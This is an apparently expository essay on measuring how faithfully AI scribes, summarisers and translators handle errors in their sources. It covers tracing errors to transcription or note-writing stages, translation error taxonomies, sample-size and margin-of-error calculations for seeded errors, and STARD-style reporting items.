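The Wikipedia figure does count facts, but when two facts contradict each other, the sampled one may be correct. The method also misses errors that no other article contradicts. An evaluator can avoid both problems by tracing a random sample of the model's claims to their source passages and checking those passages against primary records. This takes more work, but it measures $e$ directly.

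### Assigning an error to its stage

Sometimes an earlier stage of the same system corrupts the source. An AI scribe typically transcribes speech and then writes a note from the transcript. The evaluator should save the output of every stage and find the earliest point at which the wrong value appears. O'Kane and colleagues report a transcript in which "fentanyl 50 micrograms" became "fentanyl 15mg". The table lists several ways such a dose could reach a note.

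| Correct dose | Spoken | Transcript | Note | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 micrograms | 50 micrograms | 15 mg | 15 mg | Transcription; the note inherits it |
| 50 micrograms | 50 micrograms | 50 micrograms | 15 mg | Note writing |
| 50 micrograms | 50 micrograms | 15 mg | 50 micrograms | Transcription; the note silently corrects it |
| 50 micrograms | 50 micrograms | 15 mg | 5 mg | Transcription, then a new error in note writing |
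| 100 micrograms | 50 micrograms | 50 micrograms | 50 micrograms | The speaker |

Transcripts should also identify who is speaking. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of scribe technology, points out that a system can transcribe every word correctly but attribute words to the wrong person, which can turn a doctor's question into a patient's symptom.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, examined transcription and note-writing separately. They compared automatic transcripts of 14 simulated consultations with professional transcripts and graded the notes against lists of key facts. Transcripts from four platforms averaged 13.9 errors each, and 19.5% of these affected the note. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the language model may partly compensate for bad transcription. But an error can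 also be absent from the note because the note omits the topic, and omissions were the most common kind of note error. Separate codes for "silently corrected" and "omitted" would show how much the model repaired.

O'Kane and colleagues tracked what happened to each clinically significant transcription error. The raw transcripts from one system had 89. GPT-5 resolved 51, left 38 and added 4, so the corrected transcripts had 42. Speech recognition therefore caused 38 of the remaining errors and GPT-5 caused 4. A strict test of faithfulness to the raw transcript would instead count 55 unfaithful changes, 51 of which were improvements.

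Without the intermediate files, an evaluator can't make this division. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, seeded 20 interpreter mistakes into simulated consultations in Spanish and English. Eleven reached one scribe's notes and 12 reached another's. In one case, the patient's parent mentioned wheezing in Spanish and the interpreter left it out, but one scribe's note included it. That scribe probably took the detail from the Spanish, which would make the claim faithful to the recording, although it looks like a silent correction to anyone who treats the interpreter's words as the source. Rabotin and colleagues examined only the final notes, so they couldn't separate failures to transcribe Spanish from failures to use it.

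Evaluators can also run the note-writing model on both an automatic and a professional transcript of the same consultation. This is like comparing the sound and false versions of a passage, except that the errors occur naturally. Errors that regularly disappear with the professional transcript come from transcription, and those that remain come from the note-writing model or the speaker. Evaluators need to run the model several times on each transcript because its notes also vary by chance.

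### Source errors in translation research

Translation researchers already have a label for mistakes in the source. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) adapted the MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) framework for studies of machine translation. Its annotation guidelines, which *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) reproduces, include a special "Source error" category. Annotators mark the mistake in the source text, then count errors in the translation as usual, "whether or not they resulted from a source error".

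This records that the source was wrong but not how the system handled the mistake. The category is also broad. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), which uses the same guidelines, defines it only as "an error in the source", which could mean a misspelling or a false statement. *IndicMT Eval* (2022), a study of Indian languages, discards sentences with source errors, which keeps those errors from affecting the scores but also removes the cases that show how a system handles them.

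W3C's *MQM Terminology* comes closer to what a faithfulness evaluation needs. It gives every error a type, a severity and a root cause, so an annotator could mark an inherited error in the translation and name the source as its root cause. Silent corrections would still need a separate label, because the resulting text is true.

### How many claims are enough?

Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 claims from ordinary documents and 5% rest on source errors. Only 50 of them reveal how the model treats such errors. If $n$ is the number of informative claims and $f$ is the share of source errors that the model copies, the 95% margin of error is approximately

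$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

With $f$ at 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points on each side for 50 claims and about 5 points for 400 seeded claims. Getting 400 informative claims from ordinary documents would require about 8,000 claims in total.

The number of seeded errors can overstate the evidence. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, only about one in six of GPT-4o's summaries mentioned either the false name or the original. At that rate, 400 seeded errors would yield about 67 informative outputs and a margin of error of 12 percentage points. Asking questions that depend on the seeded facts avoids losing outputs this way, but it tests a different task from summarization.

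Outcomes for errors in the same document are also correlated, since a model that rejects one statement may reject the others. If each document contains $m$ seeded errors and the outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. With four errors per document and a correlation of 0.3, 400 errors provide about as much information as 211 independent ones, and the margin grows to 6.8 points. Using one error per document avoids this. Repeated runs on the same passage are correlated too, so they can't replace additional passages.

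The margin needed depends on the purpose. At $e=5\%$, a 14-point uncertainty in $f$ changes the estimated rate of false claims by only 0.7 points. A random sample of ordinary output is therefore enough to estimate the overall rates, but learning how the model behaves requires seeded errors.

The evaluator can also use the natural errors in the random sample to check whether the seeded ones are realistic. If a model copies 80% of 400 seeded errors but only 60% of 50 natural ones, the gap is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The evaluator should then use the rate for natural errors to predict how the model will handle real documents, despite that rate's wide margin, and investigate how the two sets of errors differ.

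### What to report

Medical researchers have a checklist called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) for publishing studies of test accuracy. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* explains that such guidelines help others understand and repeat a study. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended STARD to diagnostic tests that use AI. Neither version deals with summaries or retrieved documents, but most of the main items have a close counterpart in evaluations that do.

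| STARD topic | What a faithfulness report should state |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Who will read the output, and whether inherited errors count against the model |
| Index test | The judge's name, version, full prompt and pass mark |
| Reference standard | Who labelled the claims, by what rule, and how they established the truth |
| Blinding | Whether annotators saw the judge's verdicts or knew which passages were false |
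| Missing and unclear results | Numbers of refusals, omissions and ambiguous claims |
| Sample size | Numbers of documents, seeded errors and runs, and the reason for choosing them |
| Cross-tabulation | The judge's verdicts against human labels, separately for sound and false-source claims |
| Precision | Confidence intervals that allow for several claims from one document |

Reporting the full prompt along with the error rate matters because the prompt can determine that rate. When Fox and colleagues had the same model review the same 1,295 suspected errors twice, it confirmed 9.3% under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones.

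The evaluation report needs some items that STARD does not include. It should give the estimated share of claims that rest on source errors and explain how the evaluator found those errors. For seeded errors, it should describe how the evaluator chose the false values, where they appeared, and whether the rest of the text contradicted them. If anyone corrected labels after seeing the results, readers also need to know whether that person rechecked a sample of the agreements.

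The most useful result to publish is the number of source errors that the model copied, silently corrected, flagged, omitted or replaced, alongside the counts for the sound versions. Readers can use these numbers and the two-way claim counts to calculate either the unfaithfulness rate or the false-claim rate.
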